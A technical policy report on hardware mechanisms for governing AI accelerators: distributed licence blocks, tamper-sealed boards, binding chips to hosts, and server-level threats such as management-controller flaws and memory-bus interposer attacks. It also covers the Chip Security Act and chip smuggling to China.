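Petrie's off-switch design avoids the heat problem by having no enclosure. It spreads thousands of small, independent security blocks through the accelerator die. Each controls a simple but necessary operation, such as part of an addition circuit or a switch that directs data, and stops that operation unless it has recently received authorisation. The process has five steps:

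1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip sends to the authoriser, probably through the owner.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring and, if it is valid, increases the allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

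The design doesn't depend on a shutdown signal, which might never reach a chip in a hidden, shielded building. An owner cannot reuse an old licence, because the block will require one for a new number. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any previously licensed one at about 10^−25.

Disabling a single security processor can be enough to bypass a chip's protections, but in this design an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Suppose there are 10,000 blocks and each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving nearby circuits intact. A chip would then survive 5,000 edits less than 1% of the time. At an illustrative one hour and $200 per edit, those edits would take seven months of machine time and cost $1 million per chip.

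That would exceed the budget of the main attacker Petrie considers, a secret billion-dollar project that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips and so could spend at most $100,000 on each. At the $3.1 million that Patel and Nishball reported, an NVL72 rack costs about $43,000 per accelerator, so an attacker who could still buy unrestricted chips would have little reason to spend even $100,000 on unlocking one.

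**The blocks would add few transistors.** A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The engineering effort is likely to be a greater burden, because designers have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the chip, and a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

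Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add protection against voltage disturbances and against attacks that measure power use. Power-measurement attacks are hardly a concern for the main design, since a block that only checks signatures holds no secret to steal. Voltage disturbances are a concern, but the budget has room to grow. Blocks ten times larger would still take up only about 5% of the transistors, and a designer could also use fewer blocks.

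Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, so that one weakness does not disable them all. One kind, which uses no cryptography, stores 10,000 secret bits and accepts a licence only if it contains the 50 bits that the block selects at random. After about 100 licences, the owner could have seen half the bits. Petrie estimates that forging a licence would then take 2^25 guesses, or about a year at one guess a second.

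That estimate looks too high. If the owner can request a new selection after every wrong guess, each bit has a 75% chance of being right, because the owner knows half of the bits and guesses half of the others correctly. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75^50, so a forgery would take about 1.8 million attempts on average. At one or two seconds each, that is three to six weeks, which is about as long as a one-month licence lasts. The design would need longer delays or more secret bits to leave a comfortable margin.

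There are still several ways around the blocks. Anyone who steals the authoriser's private key can license every chip that accepts it, and anyone who destroys all copies of the key can shut those chips down permanently. Petrie proposes that several parties hold the signing power jointly, that they keep backups in different places, and that each batch of chips use a different key. A design flaw would also affect every block that shares the design, however many there are.

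The licence requests create a problem for owners who keep their data centres offline, because a compromised chip could use them to leak part of a model. The requests contain random numbers, which an owner cannot easily tell from encrypted data. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per round, which corresponds to several hundred blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes, and 100,000 accelerators would send 16 gigabytes in total.

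The blocks also perform only one of the governance functions, the operating licence. They do not show where a chip is or what it is computing, and do not protect the model in HBM from a probe. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular workloads or keep a signed log, but has not designed them.

Finally, other parties have to trust the people who design and make the chip. The blocks are part of the die, so an assembler cannot leave them out, but a state with influence over the design could add a hidden way to switch them off. Petrie proposes auditing the final layout, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of their circuits with the layout. Ansari considers such a compromise a more serious threat from states than laboratory attacks, because one design change would reach every chip in a production run.

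## The board as the boundary

A seal around the board would enclose the parts that supply the package with power, timing and firmware, and it would leave room for sensors, a battery and a cooling plate. Its main weakness is that a technician can take a package off one board and solder it onto another. Workshops in China already do this with graphics chips.

### Three kinds of accelerator board

The word "board" covers several products that enclose different things:

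- **A plug-in module** holds one package and its power regulators on a small board with connectors underneath. Nvidia calls its version SXM. Eight modules usually plug into a larger baseboard, which links them to each other and to the host.
- **A PCIe card** fits a standard expansion slot. It has its own regulators and firmware store, but the host processor is elsewhere in the server.
- **A combined board** also holds the host processor and its memory. The GB200 unit is one example.

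A seal around a baseboard with eight modules would be closer to a server boundary because it would enclose most of the server's expensive parts. The flexHEG design that Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024 is in effect a board boundary, because its enclosure also holds the accelerator's other components.

### What the board adds to the package

| Part | Why a governance function may depend on it | What a board seal leaves open |
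|---|---|---|
| Voltage regulators | Unstable power can make a security check fail | The board's incoming supply; commands sent to the regulators |
| Clocks | Licences may expire at a set time | Time signals from outside |
| Firmware store | It holds code and start-up settings | Updates with a valid signature |
| Debug connections | Engineers use them to read or control a chip during testing | The same contacts on a package that someone has removed |
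| Host processor and memory, on combined boards | The host encrypts traffic and may run governance software | Flaws in the host's software |

Power and clock parts matter because a digital circuit works in timed steps. At each tick of the clock, storage cells capture the results of the logic that feeds them. A drop in voltage slows the logic, and an early tick gives it less time, so either can make a cell store the wrong value. The chip usually crashes, but an error at the right moment can make it accept an invalid signature. Petrie and Aarne mention the common defence of repeating important steps and comparing the results.

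With the regulators inside the seal, an attacker can disturb only the board's incoming supply, and the regulators smooth out much of the disturbance. The currents are also easier to handle. A 1,200-watt accelerator running at about 1 volt draws roughly 1,200 amps through the package's contacts. The same power enters a board as 100 amps at 12 volts, or 24 amps at 50 volts.

Many voltage regulators accept commands over a management connection, often from a controller elsewhere in the server. An attacker who could send those commands might change the voltage without opening anything, so the designer has to block or authenticate the commands at the boundary.

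Replacing a clock is a simpler attack. Suppose a licence timer counts ticks from a clock on the board, separate from the one that drives the computing circuits. If the owner fits a clock that runs at half the intended rate, a 30-day licence lasts 60 days and the accelerator still works at full speed.

A board seal can also protect a power meter. An existing flexHEG prototype uses high-resolution power measurements, and Petrie and Aarne consider power readings difficult to falsify without physical changes. If the meter is outside the seal, the owner can make those changes, for example by routing some of the accelerator's power around the meter.

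### A security card with the highest rating

Hardware security modules are the best precedent for sealing a whole board. IBM's latest, the 4770, is a PCIe card that stores keys and encrypts data for customers such as banks. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) rates it at Level 4 overall, the highest level under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. The certificate's end date was 21 September 2026.

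According to the card's security policy (IBM, 2023), the module consists of two circuit cards, one that does the processing and one that holds the batteries. The module contains processors, working memory, flash storage and a source of random numbers, and an envelope of sensors surrounds it. Cryptsoft's entry for an older Level 4 card, the IBM 4765, also lists a time-of-day clock, which some accelerator licences would need.

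The policy lists everything that crosses the boundary: PCIe data, PCIe control signals, a serial status output, main power, battery power, an external warning signal and a USB port. The firmware doesn't use the USB port, but IBM still has to declare it.

The card responds to tampering in two ways. If the voltage goes moderately out of range, or the temperature falls below about 0 °C or rises above 83 °C, the card stays in reset until conditions return to normal, and it keeps its secrets. If someone penetrates the envelope, the voltage becomes extreme, or the temperature falls below about −38 °C or rises above 90 °C, the card erases its secrets in less than a millisecond. Erasure disables the card permanently because its start-up code cannot finish without those secrets.

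### What carries over to an accelerator

The table compares the 4770 with a GB200 board.

| | IBM 4770 | GB200 board |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Security processors, memory, batteries | Two GPUs with HBM, host processor with its memory, regulators |
| Maximum power | 23.44 watts | 2,400 watts for the GPUs alone |
| Cooling | Air flowing over the sealed module | Liquid flowing through plates on the chips |
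| Fastest external link | PCIe, about 2 gigabytes a second | NVLink, 3,600 gigabytes a second |
| What an attacker wants | The keys inside | Often the chips themselves |

The PCIe figure counts both directions and assumes the speed of PCIe 1.1, the version in IBM's data sheet.

Heat is the largest engineering difference. If the card's 23.44 watts passed evenly through 100 square centimetres of plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick, the temperature difference across the film would be about 1 °C, compared with 120 °C for the two GPUs. A sealed accelerator board would therefore probably need its cooling plates inside the enclosure and coolant pipes through the wall, and the 4770 is not an example of how to protect such pipes.

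The links differ even more. NVLink on the GB200 board carries about 1,800 times as much data as the card's PCIe link, so the card's encryption circuits would be far too slow to encrypt NVLink traffic. The practice of declaring every port still applies.

The two-stage response should also carry over, although the thresholds would need adjusting. An accelerator's normal temperature under load can be close to a limit of 83 °C. The designer could place the sensors away from the hottest silicon, but they would then be slower to detect heating there.

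False alarms would cost much more. The 4770 treats a battery below about 2.4 volts as an attack and permanently disables itself. Its owner has good reason to replace the batteries in time, because the card protects the owner's own keys. Extreme temperatures in transit can also trigger the sensors, so IBM specifies a thermally insulated box with gel packs for shipping. Patel and Nishball reported a rack price of about $43,000 per accelerator, so each two-accelerator GB200 board lost to cold in transit or a flat battery would cost $86,000. An owner of 100,000 accelerators would have 50,000 of these boards to look after.

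The card has no maintenance role, so nobody is authorized to open it for repair. The same rule would be expensive for a combined board. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, about 4,900 of the 50,000 boards will have at least one failure. Discarding those boards would throw away the host processors and about 4,750 working accelerators along with the 5,000 broken ones. A single-accelerator module would avoid that waste but leave the host outside the seal.

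### Moving chips from board to board

Solder balls attach a package to its board. A technician can melt them, lift the package off, fit new balls ("reballing") and solder the package to another board.

The clearest evidence that this works comes from the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB* describes a Chinese kit that converts it into a 48-gigabyte card for AI work. The kit includes a new circuit board with space for memory chips on both sides. A technician moved the graphics chip and its twelve memory chips to this board, added twelve more from broken cards and loaded leaked, modified firmware.

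The board costs about $142, and the extra memory brings the total to about $430. The finished cards sell for around $3,320 in China, compared with the original card's list price of $1,599. The new board also replaces the parts that a board seal is supposed to protect. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes a converted card whose board has its own voltage regulators.

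Businesses move graphics chips to new boards in volume. TechPowerUp reports that they remount RTX 4090 chips on Chinese-made boards with slimmer coolers, so that more cards fit in a server, and that the discarded boards and coolers have flooded the resale market. TweakTown describes similar memory upgrades to the RTX 4080 as a repeatable practice. According to HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB*, some traders try to get around sanctions by shipping cards without the graphics chip and memory, which Chinese modders then install.

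The evidence on data-centre accelerators is less direct. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) carries a Reuters report that about a dozen firms repair restricted Nvidia chips, mainly H100s. One handles up to 500 a month and has a test room for 256 servers. Another can repair up to 200 a month. The services include circuit board and memory repair, but the report does not mention moving packages to new boards.

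GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) comes closer. Its reporters found Chinese repair shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs and give them more memory than Nvidia's own products have. They also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips cards and sends the GPUs to Chinese companies. But "banned GPUs" can include the RTX 4090, so these findings do not establish that anyone remounts H100s in volume.

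An H100 package would probably be harder to move than a consumer chip. It is larger, so it can bend more as it heats, and a mistake could ruin the memory stacks inside. But the memory moves with the package, so the new board doesn't need any. Even consumer chips can be difficult to move. Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes a repairer who moved a chip and its memory to a board from a different model, and the rebuilt card almost failed to start.

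The cost of moving a package is unlikely to deter a smuggler. The larger repair firm charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, according to BNN Bloomberg. Even at five times the higher figure, moving a package would cost $14,000, far below the $100,000 per chip that Petrie's hypothetical attacker could afford. Smugglers currently have little reason to move packages, because accelerators work wherever they arrive. In November 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had traced one GB300 rack to the manufacturer Gigabyte Technology.

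### Why the package must refuse to work without its board

Suppose an owner breaks a board's seal and the board erases all its keys. If the package can start on any board that provides the right power, clock signals and firmware, the owner can solder it onto an unsealed board, and the erased keys won't matter. This replaces every component outside the package at once, so against an owner who wants a working chip, the board boundary protects no more than a package boundary would.

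The IBM card avoids this problem because its value is in its keys. A thief who moved the card's processor to a new board would not get the keys, and could buy a better processor legally. An accelerator, however, is still worth tens of thousands of dollars after the secrets on its board are lost.

One solution is for the board to destroy the package when it detects tampering, for example by triggering the antifuses that Petrie and Aarne suggest. This would damage the part the attacker wants to keep. But the package would survive if the sensors missed the attack, or if the board didn't have enough stored energy to respond before the attacker cut the connection.

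It is safer to make the package refuse to work unless it receives proof that it is still on its original, unbroken board. An attacker who disables the sensors and removes the package then has a chip that will not start. This requires three things:

- The package must do the checking, because an attacker can replace everything on the board.
- The proof must depend on something that the board loses when anyone breaks the seal.
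- An attacker must be unable to copy that thing or move it along with the package.

A serial number in a flash chip fails the third requirement, since a technician can copy the number or move the flash chip. The RTX 4090's firmware check doesn't meet these requirements either. According to Tom's Hardware, the card's firmware compares a device ID with the one embedded in the graphics chip. This check can detect whether the firmware matches the chip, but not whether the chip is on its original board, and modified firmware has bypassed it. Cryptographic pairing between the package and a part of the board could meet all three requirements.

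Making a chip refuse to run once it is removed from its board requires the chip manufacturer's help, which removes much of the appeal of a board seal that another company could add later. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker may find retrofitted governance hardware easier to separate from the accelerator, and suggest a retrofitted enclosure as a defence. Workshops readily remount graphics chips, so opening the enclosure would also have to destroy the package, at least if the aim is to stop smuggling.

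A board seal can be useful without refusal when the attacker wants something other than a working chip. It can protect a model during use, because moving a package to another board cuts its power, and HBM soon loses its contents without power. It can also expose a covert attacker if inspectors check the packages as well as the boards. Otherwise, an owner could move the accelerators to unsealed boards and leave the original boards in place with broken chips on them.

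## Binding accelerators to a host so that they cannot be moved

Binding makes an accelerator work only while some other approved hardware, the anchor, proves that it is present. The anchor could be a host processor, a rack controller, a device fixed to the building or the other accelerators in a group. If a workshop solders a bound chip onto a new board, the chip won't start.

A bound chip stops working by itself when it is separated from its anchor, even in a shielded building with no outside connection. A seal makes hardware hard to open, but a smuggler can carry the hardware away with the seal intact. Location checks and attestation only report to a verifier, and the chip keeps working until somebody acts on the report. Binding alone sends no reports, so the verifier learns nothing if an owner moves the chip and its anchor together.

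### A pairing protocol

A protocol for pairing one accelerator package with its host could use ordinary digital signatures and random challenges. It also needs a pairing authority, such as the manufacturer or a treaty body, to decide which pairs are legitimate.

1. **Enrolment:** During assembly, a security chip beside the host generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The authority signs a pairing record that contains the package's ID, the host's public key and a version number.
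3. **Start-up:** The package powers on with its computing circuits disabled. It checks the authority's signature on the record and sends the host a random number.
4. The host signs that number with its private key. If the signature is valid, the package enables its computing circuits and the two sides agree on a temporary session key.
5. **Use:** Every few seconds, the package sends a new random number, and the host replies with a short code computed from the session key. After several missed replies, the package stops and goes back to step 3.
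6. **Repair:** If the host fails, the authority checks the machine and signs a new record with the replacement host's public key and a higher version number.
7. The package accepts the new record and permanently rejects all earlier versions.

The host's private key must stay secret, ideally in a chip that loses the key when someone breaks the board's seal. The package needs the authority's public key in a form nobody can change and a few one-time fuses to count versions, but it needs no long-term secret. The pairing record can be in ordinary flash memory because any change would invalidate its signature. A secret shared by the host and package would be simpler, but an attacker who read it out of the package could imitate the host.

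The start-up check is almost enough for a package soldered to the same board as its host, because moving the package cuts its power. The later checks matter more when the anchor serves a whole rack or building. Without them, an owner could carry the anchor from site to site, start the accelerators at each one and leave them running for months.

An attacker can bypass the binding by compromising any one of three things: the checking circuit, the host's private key or the authority's signing key. Defeating one checking circuit unbinds one package, and stealing a host key unbinds only the packages paired with that host. A stolen authority key could unbind the whole fleet, so several parties should have to sign each record.

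### AMD's Platform Secure Boot

Some server makers already use a weaker form of binding on host processors. AMD's Platform Secure Boot ties a processor to one vendor's boards, mainly to keep malware out of the firmware. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* (2020) includes AMD's account of how it works. AMD ships its processors unlocked. When a processor first starts on a board with the feature enabled, one-time fuses in the processor permanently tie it to the vendor's firmware signing key. From then on, it works only on boards that use the same key.

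ServeTheHome discovered the feature by accident in 2018, when a processor its reviewers had tried in a Dell server stopped working in their other test systems. Lenovo also uses the feature, and Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* describes it as a way to reduce processor theft.

The lock ties the processor to a brand of board rather than to a particular machine, so a technician can replace a failed Dell board with another Dell board without asking anyone. This makes repairs easy, but it would also make smuggling easy, since the smuggler would need only a supply of boards from the same vendor. The processor checks a signature on stored firmware, and anyone can copy that firmware, so an imitation board that can run it might also pass. A host that has to answer a fresh challenge with its own private key is much harder to imitate.

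Locking at first start is also risky for governed compute, because someone who diverted an unlocked accelerator on its way from the factory could lock it to their own board. To prevent this, enrolment would have to happen before the accelerator left the manufacturer's control.

The feature has made reuse harder. Recyclers often take processors out of old servers and sell them separately, but a locked processor looks the same as an unlocked one, so a buyer may discover the lock only when the processor fails to start. ServeTheHome expects this to create more electronic waste. Dell acknowledged the trade-off but called moving processors to other vendors' systems "a rather limited use case". HPE avoids the problem by putting the root of trust in its own management controller, which checks the firmware and leaves the processor unlocked. That protects customers from malware but would not stop anyone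 from moving the processor, so secure start-up alone does not bind a processor to its host.

Owners of bound accelerators would have more to lose on resale, because each accelerator costs about $43,000 new. They could sell complete servers, or ask the authority to pair the accelerators with the buyer's hosts. ServeTheHome suggests a permanent "un-securable" setting that would let second-hand processors work anywhere except in secure systems. A smuggler would immediately use that setting on a governed accelerator, so the authority would have to approve each use, perhaps only once the chips were too old for frontier development.

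### Fixed sets of accelerators

The anchor can also be a group of other accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", an idea from a 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues. The manufacturer assembles accelerators into a pod and authorises each one to exchange data at high speed only with the others, while connections outside the pod are slow. The chips test for altered firmware or added chips, and shut down if they find either. A looser version, the adjustable cap, gives each chip a cryptographic identity and lets a regulator adjust its maximum number of partners.

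A fixed set restricts which accelerators can be joined by fast links, but not how much computation each can do. An owner can move the whole pod and it will still work, but cannot join it to other pods to train a large model. Suppose a pod has 72 accelerators that each sustain 10^15 operations a second. It would need about 4.4 years to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties, whereas 1,000 such pods working together without loss would need about 39 hours. The limit would matter much less to someone who only wanted to run finished models, because one pod can serve users alone. Fixed sets therefore suit a rule about large training runs better than an export ban meant to deny all use, although the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists them as a way to enforce export restrictions.

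The main attack is to link pods together. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass averaged training updates from one pod to another. Compromising one accelerator in each of the 1,000 pods would mean tampering with 1,000 of 72,000 chips, or 1.4%, whereas removing a licence check would mean tampering with all of them. Data could also reach another pod through the PCIe connection to the host. O'Gara and colleagues suggest slowing PCIe to discourage this, which would probably slow some legitimate work too.

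They leave open how an owner could securely replace broken chips. If 5% of accelerators fail each year and cannot be replaced, a pod of 72 shrinks to about 59 in four years. A signed membership list with a version number could solve this in the same way as the pairing record. Every remaining chip would have to receive the new list, because one that missed the update would still exchange data with the removed chip.

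### When the whole server moves

Binding an accelerator to its host does not stop smugglers who take complete servers, and at least some do. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

A larger anchor stops more of these moves. The table assumes the anchor stays behind unless it is part of the hardware the owner moves.

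| Anchor | One package moves | One server moves | One rack moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host in the server | Stops | Works | Works |
| Controller in the rack | Stops | Stops | Works |
| Device fixed to the building | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Fixed set of one rack | Computes without fast links | Computes, with fast links within the server at most | Works |

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) describes a reported smuggling case in which a building anchor might have helped. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. With a building anchor, the chips would have stopped working on arrival unless the smuggler had brought the anchor too. Inspectors could have checked one device instead of 2,400, but they would have had to keep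 checking it. The anchor could also lose its key if anyone detached it from the building.

If a hall relied on a single anchor, one failure could stop every accelerator in it, so owners would want spares. But if any one of three anchors were enough to run the accelerators, a smuggler would need to take only one. Requiring two of the three would let the hall survive one failure and force a smuggler to take two.

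An expiring licence can have a similar effect without an anchor, because the issuer can refuse to renew it for a chip whose location it cannot confirm. An earlier report from CNAS (2024) suggested adding early versions of such licences to exported chips through firmware updates. A smuggled chip would keep working until its licence expired, whereas a bound chip would stop as soon as it lost its anchor.

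### Relaying the anchor's answers

If the anchor has to stay behind, the smuggler can try to relay each challenge to it over the internet and return the reply. Like a relay meant to deceive an inspector, this one can be detected only by the delay it adds.

The time limit can be much tighter than for a location check over the internet, because the anchor should be nearby. A package could require its own server to answer within a few microseconds. A building anchor might need a limit of 10 microseconds, which would allow a relay from at most a kilometre away.

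However, a small security chip may take milliseconds to compute a signature, and an attacker with faster hardware could use the saved time to hide a long relay. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this by doing the slow work in advance. The two sides use a shared session key to compute two secret bit strings. The package then sends random bits one at a time, and the anchor immediately answers each with the next bit from the first string if the package sent a 0, or from the second string if it sent a 1.

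A relay cannot wait for the distant anchor's answer. The best it can do is guess each challenge in advance and request the matching reply from the anchor. It guesses the challenge correctly half the time, and when it is wrong it still has a 50% chance of guessing the reply. It therefore has a 75% chance of passing each round, and about a one in 100 million chance of passing 64 rounds in a row. The accelerator needs a dedicated circuit for this exchange, because ordinary software and network equipment would add unpredictable delays.

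### A compromised host

Binding proves that the anchor's key is nearby, but it doesn't prove that the host is running trustworthy software. An owner who takes over the host's software doesn't have to break the binding, because the host can keep answering challenges while it gives the accelerator a forbidden workload. This has been a practical concern. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* notice describes flaws, since fixed in server processors, that could let an attacker run unsigned start-up code.

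If the host's software can read the binding key, the owner can copy it into any number of imitation hosts. Keeping the key in a separate security chip prevents copying, but compromised software could still use that chip to answer challenges for an accelerator elsewhere. The timed exchange should therefore run between the package and the security chip without passing through host software.

### A host that fails

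Replacing a broken host requires a new pairing record, but the number of requests could be manageable. Suppose that 100,000 accelerators are in four-accelerator servers and that 2% of the parts holding binding keys fail each year. The authority would handle 500 requests a year, or about ten a week. If it could not issue new records, each year's failures would leave 2,000 working accelerators unusable, worth about $86 million at new prices.

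An owner could also abuse these requests by smuggling a server's accelerators abroad, reporting that its host had failed and asking for a record that pairs them with a new host. If the authority only checked for an unusual number of requests, it could easily miss twenty false ones, covering 80 accelerators, because the yearly total would typically vary by about 22 either way if failures are independent. It would be safer for the authority to collect the failed part and send a technician to run a timed challenge on each package before signing the new record.

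### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

US policy has so far concentrated on finding chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a centralised system of location checks based on timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It concludes that the cost would be substantial but feasible, and that the system would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, and a certified third party to run the servers.

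Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is often precise enough to identify the country but not the building. A building anchor could tie chips to one site much more precisely, and a location check or an inspection could confirm that the anchor was still in the right country.

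The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which allows software, firmware, hardware or "a physical security mechanism" and gives periodic on-site audits as an example. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists legal attestations and location trackers as other possibilities.

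Binding could fit the Act's broad definition, but the main test is whether a mechanism can reliably verify that a chip has been illegally diverted, and a bound chip that stops working without reporting it doesn't do that. The first requirements, due within a year of enactment, cover only techniques feasible at enactment, which would exclude any binding that needs new silicon. Stronger mechanisms could follow an assessment, but Rehman calculates that they might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, and the committee's text lets the Commerce Secretary decide whether to require them at all. Rehman also objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them, as the Malaysian smuggler's temporary installation shows.

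Another obstacle is that the Act may restrict features that disable chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft bill prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. If the final law keeps that rule, a binding scheme would need to let owners appeal, or at least get a new pairing promptly after a fault. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia objected in August 2025, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them. That objection applies only partly to binding, which needs no remote command to stop a chip. But a hacker who disabled the anchor could stop every accelerator that depended on it.

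Nvidia has since accepted more tracking. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI hardware to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the location and identity of GPUs. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia describes it as a verification tool, so it reports on GPUs but does not bind them to a host.

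The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it and two other export-control bills. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans to go further with a 2027 bill that would require advanced GPUs to have a verified operating licence before they could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

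## The whole server as the boundary

A seal around the whole server encloses the host processors, their memory and the small computer that manages the machine. An owner who controls any of these may be able to mislead a verifier without touching the accelerators. Host memory is the most urgent concern, because in 2025 researchers defeated the security features of current server processors with equipment costing under $1,000.

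### What the server adds

Supermicro sells a liquid-cooled server with eight accelerator modules, two host processors and 24 slots for up to 6 terabytes of memory. It also has ten expansion slots, eight drive bays and four 6,600-watt power supplies, two of them spare. The chassis has about 1.27 square metres of wall, or 0.16 square metres per accelerator, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.23 for a four-accelerator server. Technicians can swap the drives from the front without opening the case, so a seal would have to cover the drive bays too.

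Whether a component must be inside the boundary depends on how a governance function uses it. A function relies on a component if an attacker who controls it could make the function give a false result. The function merely tolerates the component if the worst the attacker could do is stop the machine.

| Component | Functions that rely on it | Functions that only tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Host processors and their memory | Workload verification through confidential computing; any governance software on the host | Licences, location checks and metering that run entirely on the accelerator |
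| Management controller | Power readings it collects; firmware checks it performs | Functions on chips that check their own firmware |
| Firmware chips | Checks whose first code is in these chips | Checks that start from unchangeable code on a die and reject old versions |
| Storage drives | Usage totals or licence records kept only on a drive | Functions that keep those records in secure memory on a die |
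| Network cards | Traffic recording on the card | Functions that encrypt data before it reaches the card |

Storing licence records on a drive, even an encrypted one, would require a counter elsewhere that can only move forward. Without it, an owner could copy the encrypted drive, use up an allowance and then restore the copy to regain the allowance.

Firmware checks and signed reports also need different protection. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) points out that only signing requires a secret, so an attacker who reads everything in a component can forge its signed power readings but cannot defeat its firmware checks.

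### What a management controller can do

A baseboard management controller is a small computer with its own processor, firmware and network connection. It runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the host is off, so operators can fix the machine remotely. It can usually turn the power on and off, restart the host, replace firmware, start the host from a remote disk image, and read temperatures and power use.

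The owner legitimately has all these powers, so a verifier who takes power readings from an ordinary management controller is relying on a computer the owner can reprogram.

Security flaws make this worse. In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's management firmware, which many server makers use. The flaw let an attacker on the network take over the controller without a password, and it received the highest possible severity score. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited.

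In September 2025, Binarly, another firmware security company, disclosed two flaws in Supermicro's controllers. An administrator could use them to install modified firmware that still passed the signature check. For governed compute, these flaws are more worrying than the one in MegaRAC, because the owner already has an administrator's password.

Sealing the case does not fix such flaws. The controller's network port has to cross the boundary so that operators can restart a sealed machine. A designer could restrict the port to a few commands, such as restarting the host and reading its status, and require the verifier's signature on any firmware update. The restriction would have to be in hardware that the controller's firmware cannot change.

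### A removable control module

Server makers have begun to move the management controller from the main circuit board to a plug-in card. The standard for these cards is the Datacenter Secure Control Module, or DC-SCM. Petrie and Aarne report that the module in NVL72 trays has the same electrical interfaces as the standard but is about 10% smaller. One module design can serve many boards, and an operator who needs better security hardware can replace only the module.

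A company other than the accelerator's maker could supply the module, which helps governance, but the owner can remove it as easily as the verifier can install it.

A designer might therefore leave the module outside the seal, in its own tamper-resistant case, so that technicians could replace it without opening the server, but this would save few openings. If 2% of modules and 5% of accelerators failed each year, about 500 of 25,000 four-accelerator servers would need a new module annually, while about 4,600 would need opening anyway because an accelerator had failed.

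Leaving the module outside would also expose its connector, through which an attacker could feed false readings to an intact module.

The module therefore belongs inside the boundary if a governance function relies on it. Because the module is removable, a verifier can still install one from a trusted supplier just before sealing the server and replace it during a supervised repair. The server should also not start with an unknown module, which can be enforced with the same kind of pairing that can bind an accelerator to its host.

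### Three attacks on the memory bus

Intel and AMD sell server processors with confidential computing features that encrypt a program's data in memory. The memory is on separate modules in slots beside the processor, and the data travels to them over wires called the memory bus.

In 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. They call this board an interposer, but it is different from the wiring layer of the same name inside an accelerator package.

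| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory accesses | Exposes protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Extracts an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted traffic | Extracts Intel attestation keys and signing keys from protected programs on AMD |

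WireTap and TEE.fail work because a server processor that writes the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result both times. An observer who cannot decrypt the data can still recognise repeated values, and the researchers used these patterns to work out secret keys. Intel's earlier memory encryption for personal computers prevented this by varying the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) states that Intel gave up that protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

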